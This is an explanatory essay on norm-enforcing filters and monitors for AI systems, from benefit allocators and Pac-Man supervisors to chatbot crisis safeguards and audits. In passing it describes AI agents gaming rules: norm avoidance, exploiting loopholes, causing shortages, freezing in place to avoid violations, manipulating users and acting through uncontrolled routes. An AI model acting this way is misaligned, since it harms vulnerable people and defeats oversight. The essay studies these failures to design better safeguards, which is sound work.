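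1. It continues payments and treatment at a level that keeps each person at or above the floor. For Ana and Ben this is (1, 2), since repeating last month's (0.5, 2) would fail Ana.
2. The agency has already set aside the money and staff to maintain it until someone decides what to do. If that takes two months, Ana and Ben's fallback needs 1 unit in reserve.
3. The agency can correct its mistakes afterwards. It can write off an overpayment, but it can't undo the harm from a missed course of treatment.
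4. It works even if the affected person doesn't apply, complain or answer a letter.
5. It doesn't take the money from someone else who is close to the floor.
6. A named official has to make a decision by a fixed date, so that an emergency measure doesn't become permanent by neglect.

The reserve guarantees that Ana and Ben both stay at their floors while the official decides, but it doesn't make the money last longer. If the agency holds back 1 unit, their combined margin lasts eight months instead of ten, and the reserve covers the other two. If the agency has no reserve and no prospect of more money, no fallback meets the first condition, and the agency has to decide in advance who will bear the shortfall.

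### Exceptions and duties that follow a breach

Some apparent conflicts between rules are really exceptions. Medicaid normally requires ten days' notice before a cut, but five days are enough in a case of probable fraud. In temporal logic, the programmer has to write every exception into the formula it modifies. Defeasible deontic logic states the general rule and the exception separately:

- notice sent less than ten days ago ⇒ the agency must not cut
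- probable fraud, and notice sent at least five days ago ⇝ the agency may cut

The arrow ⇒ marks a default, which holds unless something overrides it. The arrow ⇝ marks a defeater, which blocks a default without creating a duty, so the agency may cut on the sixth day but doesn't have to. Strict rules, the third kind, allow no exceptions. If two defaults conflict, a ranking determines which one applies.

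A duty that arises after a breach is different from an exception. If the agency cuts Ben's services without notice or excuse, it should restore them and repay what he lost. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and a standard example concerns a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed. Hatschka and colleagues explain that the seaside clause is an exception, so an owner by the sea who builds a fence of any colour does nothing wrong. An inland owner with a white fence has still broken the rule against fences, but has met the duty that applies after the breach.

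Confusing the two would give an optimiser a loophole. If the programmer wrote "the agency may cut without notice if it later repays", an allocator could cut everyone's services without notice and repay only those who complained.

A filter based on ordinary temporal logic has trouble with such duties. A designer can add a formula requiring repayment within 30 days of every wrongful cut, but a wrongful cut makes the notice formula permanently false, so the combined rule is false whether or not the agency repays. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) gives the handling of such duties as one reason to prefer defeasible deontic logic. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) presents a later method that uses temporal logic but trains the agent to minimise penalties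 for violations. In the paper's case studies, this method handled both exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations.

### A supervisor that reasons about norms

The first version of the supervisor dates from 2021, when Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a theorem prover to the control loop of an agent that had already learned to play *Pac-Man*. Pac-Man normally scores extra points by eating ghosts while they are scared. In the "vegan" version of the game, eating them is against the rules. At each step, the supervisor works as follows:

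1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts.
2. It applies "counts as" rules that connect available actions with the words in the norms. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach in that direction.
3. The theorem prover derives which actions the norms forbid or require.
4. The supervisor removes the actions that break a norm, and the agent picks the best of the rest.
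5. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it follows minus the number it violates, and recommends the highest scorer as the lesser evil.

The supervisor also records every violation and its circumstances. The researchers used this record to write additional norms that achieved full compliance in a "vegetarian" version, where Pac-Man may eat only one of the two ghosts. Because the supervisor computes compliance during the game, it can accept new norms without retraining the agent. A benefits agency could use "counts as" rules to close loopholes, for example by specifying that moving someone to a lower care band counts as cutting their services.

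The lesser-evil score would work badly for Ana and Ben. In month 11, splitting the shortfall equally (0.75, 1.75) breaches two floors, so it scores worse than any plan that breaches one. The plans (1, 1.5) and (2.5, 0) get the same score because both breach only Ben's floor, although he falls 0.5 units below it under the first and 2 units below it under the second. An agent that picks the more rewarding of the two would choose (2.5, 0). To prevent this, the designer would have to add lower floors, so that a deeper fall breaks more norms.

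Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also used the supervisor during training to penalise the agent for each action that broke a norm. The table shows results from 1,000 test games in a small maze with one ghost.

| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
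| Supervisor during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

The supervisor alone enforced the rule, but the agent played badly because it had never learned to plan around blocked moves. Training with penalties alone taught the agent to plan, but it still broke the rule 142 times. Using both worked best on almost every measure, which suggests that an agency should train its allocator with the same rules that the filter enforces.

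In a larger maze with two ghosts, an agent without norms ate about 1,670 ghosts in 1,000 games. With the supervisor it ate 43, and with both methods it ate 21. Most of the remaining violations probably happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts and every move meant eating one. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it doesn't stop Pac-Man from entering such a trap. A shield with an adequate model would block the earlier move into the trap if another route was safe. When Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with a different logic program, Pac-Man still ate 31 ghosts per 1,000 vegan games.

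Neufeld also tried a training method that gives the norms strict priority over the score. It worked in the small maze, but in the larger one Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it couldn't break any rule. An allocator trained to avoid wrongful cuts above all else could similarly end up never granting a benefit that it might later have to cut. A system with rules against harmful actions therefore also needs rules that require it to help.

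The training penalties can't yet handle duties that arise after a breach. Neufeld shows that an agent that fails in its duty gets the same penalty whether or not it then does the second-best thing. An agent trained this way would have no more reason to restore Ben's services after a wrongful cut than to leave him without them.

### Stakeholders who argue about the rules

The supervisor needs a list of exceptions in advance. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), has software models of stakeholders, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, argue about whether a norm applies in a given situation. Each model, called an avatar, contributes arguments based on the current facts and identifies which arguments attack which others.

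Suppose the norm requires the agency to give Ben ten days' notice before cutting his services. The agency's avatar attacks the norm by arguing that fraud is probable. Ben's avatar attacks that argument by replying that the only evidence is an unverified claim by a former partner. Nobody counters this reply, so the fraud argument is defeated and the norm applies again. If the agency has cut Ben's services on the sixth day, the system records a violation.

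When two arguments attack each other and neither wins, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. If the tie remains, the system treats the norm as defeated and records no violation, so an unresolved dispute removes Ben's protection. An agency could reverse this default so that the norm applies until someone shows that it doesn't.

This system judges the state that an action has already produced, so it trains the agent rather than filtering its actions at runtime. The agent learns to predict both its future reward and its future violations. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted violations are within a set limit. If no action meets the limit, it picks from those with the fewest predicted violations. Alcaraz tests the system in several simulated taxi environments, tracking reward and violations during training, and leaves formal guarantees to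 future work.

The thesis also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent brings about the exception that frees it from a norm. The Medicaid notice rules make an exception for people whose mail comes back undeliverable. An allocator that gains from quick cuts could learn to send letters to old addresses. The letters would come back, the exception would apply, and the record would show no violation. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance and tests them in scenarios that vary whether the agent or something outside it triggers the exception, and whether the agent could have reached its goal without breaking any norm. In a benefits office, a filter could allow the exception only if an independent record shows that the agency used the person's latest address.

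### Gradual correction and the return of the weight

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose gradual correction to complement hard limits and to cover norms, such as fairness and privacy, that are difficult to write as strict rules. Their filter chooses the action u that minimises:

‖u − u_task‖² + η × Σ kᵢ × max(0, −φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the margin by which the action meets norm i, kᵢ is the importance of that norm, and η sets the overall strength of the correction. The penalty is zero if the action meets every norm and is otherwise proportional to the size of the breach.

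One advantage of this design is that the problem always has a solution under mild mathematical conditions, so the filter would still return a plan for Ana and Ben in month 11. Batzorig and colleagues also add up the breaches over time, giving less weight to later ones, and call the total "mechanical guilt". An auditor could use this total to spot a system that commits many small breaches.

The objection to enforcing a welfare floor this way is that it turns the floor back into a weight. Suppose the agency's budget is back at 4 units, the optimiser proposes (4, 0), both norms have an importance of 1, and η is 4. Ben is 1 unit above his floor and loses 2 a month, so he needs 1 unit, and the filter gives him 1. Then a large bill raises his loss to 4 units and his need to 3. The filter still gives him only 1 unit, and he falls 2 below his floor. A hard filter would return (1, 3), which keeps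 both people from falling below their floors.

The filter stops at 1 unit because each further unit for Ben adds more than the last to the penalty for departing from the proposal, while the penalty for his shortfall stays at 4 per unit. An η of 12 would protect him in this case, but a larger bill could require a higher value. A second version of the method plans several steps ahead and subtracts the weighted breaches from the reward, so it has the same weakness as the fixed penalty in the allocator example.

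The filter also reduced breaches in the experiments but did not eliminate them. Four simulated agents moved towards separate goals in a shared space and came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Giving each agent rules about its own behaviour reduced this only to 17.9%. Adding rules about pairs of agents and the whole group reduced it to 2.4%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that their filter still needs to be compared with a shield.

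An agency can combine the two approaches by keeping the floor as a hard limit and solving a penalised problem only when no plan can meet the floor. But this creates an incentive for the optimiser to cause shortages. While the hard limit holds, the optimiser has to keep Ben at his floor. If the agency's reserves run out, the penalised problem may return the plan closest to the optimiser's proposal, which gives Ana more at Ben's expense.

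The agency can remove this incentive by ignoring the proposal when it decides who bears a shortfall, for example by dividing the loss equally or holding a lottery. It should also record how the shortage arose. In a similar example from Neufeld, a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital deserves no penalty, but an agent whose own earlier choices made the conflict unavoidable might. An agency that lost part of its funding is like the parent, but an agency whose allocator spent the winter reserve in autumn helped cause its own shortage.

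## Filtering conversations to prevent psychological harm

Many chatbot safeguards check one message at a time and block any that falls into a forbidden category, such as instructions for self-harm. But a chatbot that refuses to answer can also harm someone in distress. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues that in education, therapy and care, harm often builds up over a whole exchange.

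Suppose a lonely man tells a chatbot every evening that his friends have let him down. Each reply is kind and takes his side. No single reply would worry a reader, but after two months he has stopped answering his friends' calls.

### State, action and safe set in a conversation

Ramnauth and colleagues treat a conversation as a system that a filter can control. The state includes the messages so far and an estimate of the user's mood, and the action is usually the next reply. A reply is admissible if it keeps the conversation in the safe set however the user responds:

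A_safe(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) ∈ S_safe for every ξ}

Here f(s, a, ξ) is the next state, and ξ covers anything unpredictable, such as the user's answer.

If the safe set describes the user's state of mind, this condition rules out every reply, because any reply could upset somebody. If it describes only the chatbot's conduct, such as never encouraging self-harm, a filter can enforce the condition, but the user may get worse even if the chatbot follows every rule.

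The condition also checks only one step ahead. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a user who says that nobody would care if they disappeared. A reply that offers sympathy and suggests some rest is polite and breaks no obvious rule, but the user may answer that they have already decided. As an extension, the paper proposes a filter that uses a second model to predict the user's next messages and rejects replies that often lead to such an escalation. The predictions would be only as good as the second model's simulation of how a suicidal person talks.

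### The Grounded Observer

The paper's own filter, the Grounded Observer, works as follows:

1. A base model proposes a reply.
2. Feature extractors turn the conversation and the reply into measurements, such as the reply's length or the user's apparent frustration.
3. Rules compare these measurements with limits. Each rule returns a short explanation of any deviation and a score for its size.
4. Each rule has a tolerance, and a reply passes if its deviation is no larger than that. Rules against serious harm get almost no tolerance, while rules about style get more.
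5. If a reply fails, the observer tells the base model what was wrong and asks for another, up to a fixed number of attempts. It can also use a fallback reply prepared in advance.

In the paper's example, a rule requires empathy whenever the user is frustrated. The system estimates the user's frustration at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high enough for the rule to apply, so the reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy.

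| Reply's empathy score | Shortfall | With a tolerance of 0.05 | With a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | Rejected | Rejected |

When the observer accepts the reply that scores 0.47, it can still advise the base model to show more empathy next time. But a chatbot could fall 0.03 short in every reply and still pass each time. A designer could catch this with a rule that covers the whole conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest such a rule for a tutoring program. The program would keep a running score of how harsh its recent feedback has been and allow only gentler replies as the score neared a limit. A control barrier function similarly restricts a system's actions more tightly as its safety margin shrinks.

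Asking for new replies until one passes also gives the observer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the base model produces only unsuitable replies, and the observer wrongly accepts each with 10% probability. With a first reply and three retries, the chance that an unsuitable reply gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A prepared fallback avoids this risk, but it may sound cold or fail to address what the person said.

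Ramnauth and colleagues state that the framework provides no absolute formal guarantees, because it can only estimate the state of a conversation and because social norms are hard to turn into measurable rules. If the feature extractors miss a user's frustration, the empathy rule never applies and nobody notices the failure.

### Small talk, autism training and schools

The first deployment was a robot that makes small talk. For *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) first recorded 150 conversations between volunteers and three language models told to chat casually. As the conversations went on, the models' replies became wordier, more specific and less coherent. One volunteer felt that the chatbot was leading the conversation "down a rabbit hole" by amplifying whatever feelings the volunteer expressed.

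The researchers then added an observer to GPT-3.5 and recorded 50 more conversations. Of the model's 250 replies, the observer flagged 106 (42.4%) but let them through with advice for the next turn. It made the model rewrite another 14 (5.6%), with at most three attempts each. To avoid long delays, the program decided partly at random whether to require a rewrite, so even a reply that broke the rules badly could reach the user.

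People preferred the robot's replies when it had an observer. In a test with 25 volunteers, 21 were dissatisfied with the replies without the observer, while 23 described the replies with it in terms such as natural and relevant. Another 100 people watched videos of both versions and rated the one with the observer 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on four ten-point scales. These scales measured qualities such as naturalness and responsiveness, so the study doesn't show whether the observer protected anyone's wellbeing.

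The second deployment put a robot in the homes of autistic adults who wanted to practise small talk. *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2025) reports a survey of 50 autistic adults in which 70% wanted to manage their anxiety about conversation better, but only 20% had received formal training. After a week with the robot, participants made notable progress in starting conversations and eye contact, and said they enjoyed the training. A week is too short to show whether such gains last.

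In these homes, the most important safety decision was often not to start a session. The system used a camera to count the people present and a microphone to tell live conversation from television. If several people seemed to be talking, it skipped the session. The robot also had to keep to its role as a trainer, because if it began acting as a friend or an unqualified counsellor, it could do harm without saying anything offensive.

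In the third deployment, a robot worked for a month in a school room where children aged about 5 to 11 go to calm down. It offered small talk, breathing exercises, drawing and storytelling. Each activity had its own observer, and a higher-level observer started, stopped and switched activities. For example, it could move the robot from conversation to breathing exercises if a child became fixated on one topic. Timing mattered more than wording, since an upset child may feel dismissed by a slow answer. In the small-talk study, people who mentioned the robot's pauses in the observer version had called them human-like or thoughtful.

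The 2026 paper describes how the researchers configured this system but gives no figures for how quickly children calmed down. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that their three deployments don't prove the observer outperforms other methods. They present the deployments as evidence that such a system can run with real users.

### Learning to recover instead of refusing

The Grounded Observer depends on human-written rules about replies. Pandya and colleagues instead train a filter, ReGuard, on the outcomes of actions. ReGuard is meant to replace a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety, whereas many existing filters would only refuse.

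One of their tasks shows why this requires looking ahead. A shopping assistant must get a cart below a $50 budget and can remove only a few items before checkout. Suppose the cart holds $90 of goods, the assistant can remove two more items, and the two most expensive items cost $25 and $20. Removing those two brings the total to $45. If the assistant removes a $5 item first, the total falls, but the lowest it can then reach is $60, so the assistant is certain to fail.

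ReGuard learns a score Q for each action by trial and error in a simulator:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × m′ + γ × min(m′, best Q in the next state)

Here z is the model's internal representation of the situation, m′ is the safety margin after the action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, Q approximates the lowest future margin, which reachability-based filters also use. At runtime, ReGuard lets an action through if its score is positive and otherwise substitutes the action it has learned is safest.

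In the main test, a driving simulation, the models received only text descriptions of the road and obstacles. The table shows how each model performed when it chose every action itself.

| Who chose the actions | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A filter with exact knowledge of the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
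| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard is a small model, so training on outcomes compensated for a large difference in size. But it overestimated its ability to recover. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery failed.

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a filter based on LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The filter stopped the simulation whenever it predicted a crash. This produced the fewest crashes, but the cars reached their goal no more often than without a filter, and a real car can't stop instantly. Adding a separate recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier predicted crashes too late for recovery to work.

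In the shopping task, ReGuard kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting positions. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, while three smaller models succeeded from four or five.

A third task is closer to conversation because the filter could only advise a simulated driver. ReGuard stepped in when the driver's intended action looked dangerous, which raised the share of safe trips from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so the filter only had to find persuasive words. In one example, it stressed the danger and put its advice in capitals. This is reasonable when a car is about to crash, but a filter trained to keep people safe by whatever words work could also learn to frighten or manipulate someone in distress.

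None of these tasks involves psychological harm. Pandya and colleagues say that their method needs a simulator that reliably signals whether an outcome was safe, and that many fields have none. A driving simulator registers every crash, but nobody has a simulator that reliably shows whether a sentence will make a suicidal person safer. A language model could play the suicidal user, but the filter would then learn which replies make the model's text calmer, and those replies may not help a real person. Researchers can't ethically test harmful replies on real people, and a company rarely learns what happened to someone who stopped writing.

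### How ChatGPT responds to suicidal users

Companies already run safeguards for people in crisis. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, respond with empathy and refer people to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Classifiers block replies that go against this training.

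In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, then offer a harmful answer many messages later. Some dangerous content also got through because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. The company said this model applied its safety guidelines more consistently. As a filter's fallback, this rerouting continues the conversation instead of ending it.

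OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users were affected and how well an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, responded to them. The last two columns show the share of test cases in which the model behaved as OpenAI wanted.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
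| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests for emotional reliance and mental health consist of deliberately difficult cases. Their error rates therefore don't represent ordinary use, and we can't conclude that 9% of those 1.2 million people got a bad answer. For real conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI estimated only that undesired replies had become 65% less common, without giving the rate itself.

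OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but did not say whether the figure applies to individual replies or whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, only about 36% of 20-reply conversations would have only acceptable replies.

OpenAI's scores measure how closely replies match the company's own description of a good reply. Mental health clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The scores don't show whether people became safer after reading the replies.

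In a 2026 post, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. So far they cover self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help a lonely man who is slowly losing his friends.

### California's law and outside tests

California requires some of these safeguards by law. Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. To offer one, an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

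The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but sets no minimum accuracy. The yearly number of referrals is also a poor measure of accuracy, because an operator could report a large number while missing many people at risk and referring many who are not.

Independent evidence is still limited. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that clinicians found 52% fewer problematic answers than with the older GPT-4o. The station calls the clinicians independent, but OpenAI organised the review. KTNV also mentions a study the American Psychiatric Association published a few months earlier, which found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually avoided direct answers to the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent with less extreme ones. That study came out before OpenAI's October update,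 so it can't confirm the improvement.

### Why most alarms are false

Every crisis safeguard has to detect the crisis first, and this is hard because so few users are in one. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of people at risk and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. These figures are hypothetical, since OpenAI's post doesn't give the accuracy of its detectors. Among a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, the results would be:

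| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

Of the 11,410 alarms, 1,425 are correct, or about one in eight. For 800 million users, this detector would raise about 8 million false alarms a week and still miss 60,000 people at risk. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

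For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to correctly clear 99.86% of the people who are not at risk. A designer can usually achieve this only by raising the alarm threshold, which misses more people in danger. On a counselling service where 30% of users are at risk, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Checking every message makes false alarms more common. If each message from someone who is not at risk has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a person who sends 50 messages a week has about a 40% chance of raising at least one in a given week.

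A second check can make alarms more reliable. If another detector with the same accuracy examined every alarm and made independent errors, about 93% of the alarms it confirmed would be correct, but the two together would miss 146 people per million users instead of 75. In practice, both would analyze the same text and share many errors. A novelist's draft of a suicide note could trigger both, and both could miss someone who hides their intentions behind jokes.

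### When the intervention does harm

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. If a chatbot shows a hotline number to someone who is writing a novel, the writer loses a few seconds. If it calls the police, officers may arrive at the home of someone who was never in danger. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, B the benefit of intervening for a person at risk and C the harm to a person who isn't. Intervening does more good than harm on average if:

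p × B > (1 − p) × C

When one alarm in eight is right, responding to alarms does more good than harm only if the benefit of responding to a correct alarm (B) is more than seven times the harm of responding to a false one (C). Showing a hotline number easily meets this condition. Sending police might not, especially since a visit can also harm someone who really is at risk.

This calculation lets a benefit to one person outweigh a harm to another. A welfare floor would not allow that when the harm is as serious as detention in a psychiatric ward. A filter that protects everyone therefore has to limit what it does to a person when the evidence is weak, even if stronger action would save more lives in total.

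Privacy is one such limit. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, although it might report an imminent threat of serious violence to others. Users may also learn that certain words bring the police or end the conversation. Those who most need help may then avoid these words, and the detector will miss more of these users.

Milder mistakes can do harm too. Someone who describes an old grief and gets a standard crisis message may feel that nobody is listening. A chatbot can ask what the person meant before it does anything drastic. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest this when several observers disagree about a reply. But their work in schools shows that questions can add to the strain on someone already overwhelmed, and that a short sentence or silence may help more.

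OpenAI has also considered letting users choose a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could alert in severe cases, with the user's prior consent. Consent makes a false alarm less intrusive, and choosing the contact lets users avoid a relative who would make things worse. This option doesn't help people who have no one to name.

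## Checking a claim that a welfare floor is enforced

Most of the evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards work comes from OpenAI, and an agency that buys a benefits allocator could similarly depend on its vendor for evidence. Suppose a vendor claims that with its filter "no household falls below the floor", and cites a pilot year in another region with 10,000 households and no recorded breach. These figures are invented. An auditor could check the claim in six steps.

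### The claim with its assumptions

The auditor first asks the vendor to write down exactly what the filter guarantees. An honest statement might be that every household on the register has an estimated score of at least 40 each month, as long as its records are correct, its needs stay within the model's range, the budget covers all the minimum grants and every decision passes through the filter.

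This claim is much weaker because it concerns estimated scores and leaves out anyone who has dropped off the register. The guarantee that Bajcsy and Fisac prove for human–AI interaction is similarly limited, because it holds only if people act within the range the model allows. In engineering, the operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a guarantee should hold. If the vendor's domain excludes months in which energy prices jump, the agency needs to know how often such months occur.

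The pilot's clean record adds little evidence that the floor is enforced. Even if the pilot recorded every breach and the households' risks were independent, a year without a breach among 10,000 households could show only that the yearly risk of a breach is probably below 0.03% per household.

### Cases that affected people judge

Next, the auditor checks whether a score of 40 means what the agency thinks it means. Interviewers visit 300 randomly chosen households that the filter passed and write an account of how each one lives. A panel of people who depend on such benefits, or care for someone who does, reads the accounts without seeing the scores.

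The panel judges 24 of the 300 households (8%) to be below an acceptable minimum. The 95% interval is about 5% to 12%, or roughly 500 to 1,200 of the 10,000 households. The first assumption to fail is therefore that a household with an adequate score is above the floor. The vendor's claim would be false even if the filter worked as designed.

The cases also show what to fix in the score. In 14 of them, the score includes income but not the cost of running medical equipment at home. In the other 10, one person lacks what they need even though the household's score is acceptable.

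When panel members disagree, the agency should treat the split verdict as a gap in the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests using AI systems to generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. For example, the panel could compare a household that spends one month at 38 and the rest of the year at 70 with one that stays at 41 all year. The strictest floor rejects only the first household, though the panel may think the second is worse off.

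### Predictions and outcomes

The audit continues because the other assumptions may fail too, and each needs a different repair. To test the model, the auditor compares its predictions with outcomes the vendor did not use to build it. These should come from a later year. If the auditor splits the records at random instead, the same mild winter will appear in both halves, and the test won't show how well the model predicts outcomes in a cold one.

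A small average error across all households can hide large errors for the households that a plan harms. Suppose the model is off by only 2 points on average, but for the 400 households whose care the agency cut, it predicted a 3-point fall in welfare and the actual fall was 9 points. The auditor should therefore test the model on the plans the allocator prefers, where over-optimistic predictions are most likely.

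Some predictions can't be checked against outcomes. For example, if caseworkers have never withdrawn night care from people who live alone, there is no record of what happens when they do. The auditor should list such actions as untested, and the filter should block them until there is better evidence.

### Actions that bypass the filter

A filter can't protect people from decisions that don't pass through it, so the auditor lists everything the agency does that can lower a household's welfare, including debt collection, reassessments, removal from the register and letting an application lapse. The list must cover actions by staff and contractors as well as by the allocator.

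The auditor then compares the filter's log with an independent record of payment changes. Suppose the bank made 10,412 changes in March but the filter checked only 10,203, because a debt-recovery program made the other 209 directly to deduct old overpayments. The auditor also submits a forbidden cut for a fictitious household through each route that can change a payment, to see whether the filter stops it. Incidents in 2026 showed AI agents acting through routes that their controls did not cover.

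### A trial without authority

Before letting the filter block anything, the agency runs it in shadow mode. The filter checks real proposals and records which ones it would block, while caseworkers continue to make the decisions. The agency can't let a dangerous cut go ahead just to test the filter, so caseworkers visit every household with a proposal the filter would have blocked.

Suppose the allocator makes 20,000 proposals in six months. The filter flags 500, and caseworkers conclude that 125 of these would have pushed a household below the floor and that the other 375 are false alarms. Reviewing only the flagged proposals can't show how many dangerous ones the filter missed, so the agency also follows up a random 1,000 of the 19,500 that the filter passed, and finds that 10 led to a breach. That suggests about 195 breaches among all the passed proposals, so the filter flagged only 125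 of about 320 dangerous proposals, or 39%.

A shadow trial can't show how people will behave once the filter has authority. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which a self-driving car's safety record stops being a reliable guide because human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Landlords and caseworkers may also adapt to the filter, so the agency should give it authority in one district first.

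### Records by group

Once the filter is running, the agency tracks breaches, interventions, false alarms and complaints for each group. It also needs a figure from outside its own records, such as one from random home interviews. The table shows yearly numbers per 1,000 households.

| | Person answers the survey | Someone else answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 60 | 9 |
| False alarms | 40 | 7 |
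| Complaints | 30 | 4 |
| Breaches in the agency's records | 5 | 1 |
| Breaches estimated from interviews | 8 | 35 |

The interviews suggest that people who rely on someone else to answer are over four times as likely to be below the floor, even though they seem to be doing very well on the first four measures. They also suggest that the filter rarely steps in for these people because it doesn't detect their problems. A drop in interventions over time is just as ambiguous, since the allocator may have learned to make better proposals or found harmful ones that the filter passes.

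### Running estimates of fairness

The agency could update some of these comparisons after every decision. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues built monitors that estimate the gap between two groups at any moment, with a margin of error. The monitors need no model of how the decision-maker chooses or how people will react, so an outside watchdog could run them.

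In their main example, a bank lends to people from two groups. A borrower's credit score rises by 1 point after a repaid loan and falls by 1 after a default. The monitor estimates the gap between the groups' average scores, but each loan changes the average that it is trying to measure. It therefore removes the known changes from each observation, averages the results, and adds the changes back:

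current average ≈ (1/t) × Σ (xₛ − Dₛ) + Dₜ

Here xₛ is the score of the applicant at step s, t is the number of applicants so far, and Dₛ is the total change in the group's average before step s. Suppose a group has 10 members, and the first three applicants score 5, 6 and 4. The first two repay, and each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. The estimated starting average is (5 + 5.9 + 3.8)/3 = 4.9, so the estimated current average is 4.9 + 0.2 = 5.1.

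The margin of error for one group is √(2σ²/t × ln(2/δ)), where σ is the highest possible score, t is the number of observations and δ is the permitted chance of error. For welfare scores from 0 to 100 and 95% confidence in the gap between two groups, the margin is about 19 points with 1,000 observations of each group and about 6 with 10,000. If the monitor tracked the share of people below the floor, 10,000 observations of each group would give a margin of about 6 percentage points, far too wide to detect rare breaches. The confidence level applies to each estimate separately, so an agency that reacts to the first alarming estimate will raise more false alarms than one would expect from a 5% error rate.

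In a second example, an allocator divides a limited number of inspectors among places where incidents occur, as a child protection service might. Incidents become more frequent in places that inspectors don't visit. The monitor estimates how much the probability that an incident is discovered differs between two places.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on simulations of both examples, and the estimates closely matched the true values. An update took an average of 3 millionths of a second in the lending example and 28 millionths in the inspection example. But the monitor needs a rule for how each observed event changes a group's average. The lending example defines a fixed change in credit score, but nobody has such a rule for how a care cut affects a district's welfare. A rent increase that the monitor doesn't observe would also make its estimate wrong. The agency could avoid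 the problem by interviewing a new random sample every quarter, but warnings would then come later.

Monitors can reveal harm that a filter's rule permits. In the lending simulations, one bank gave eligible applicants from both groups equal chances, while another maximised its reward. The second bank became fairer over time, as measured by the gap in credit scores. A filter enforcing equal chances would have approved the first bank's policy throughout, because its rule didn't cover the loans' later effects on people.

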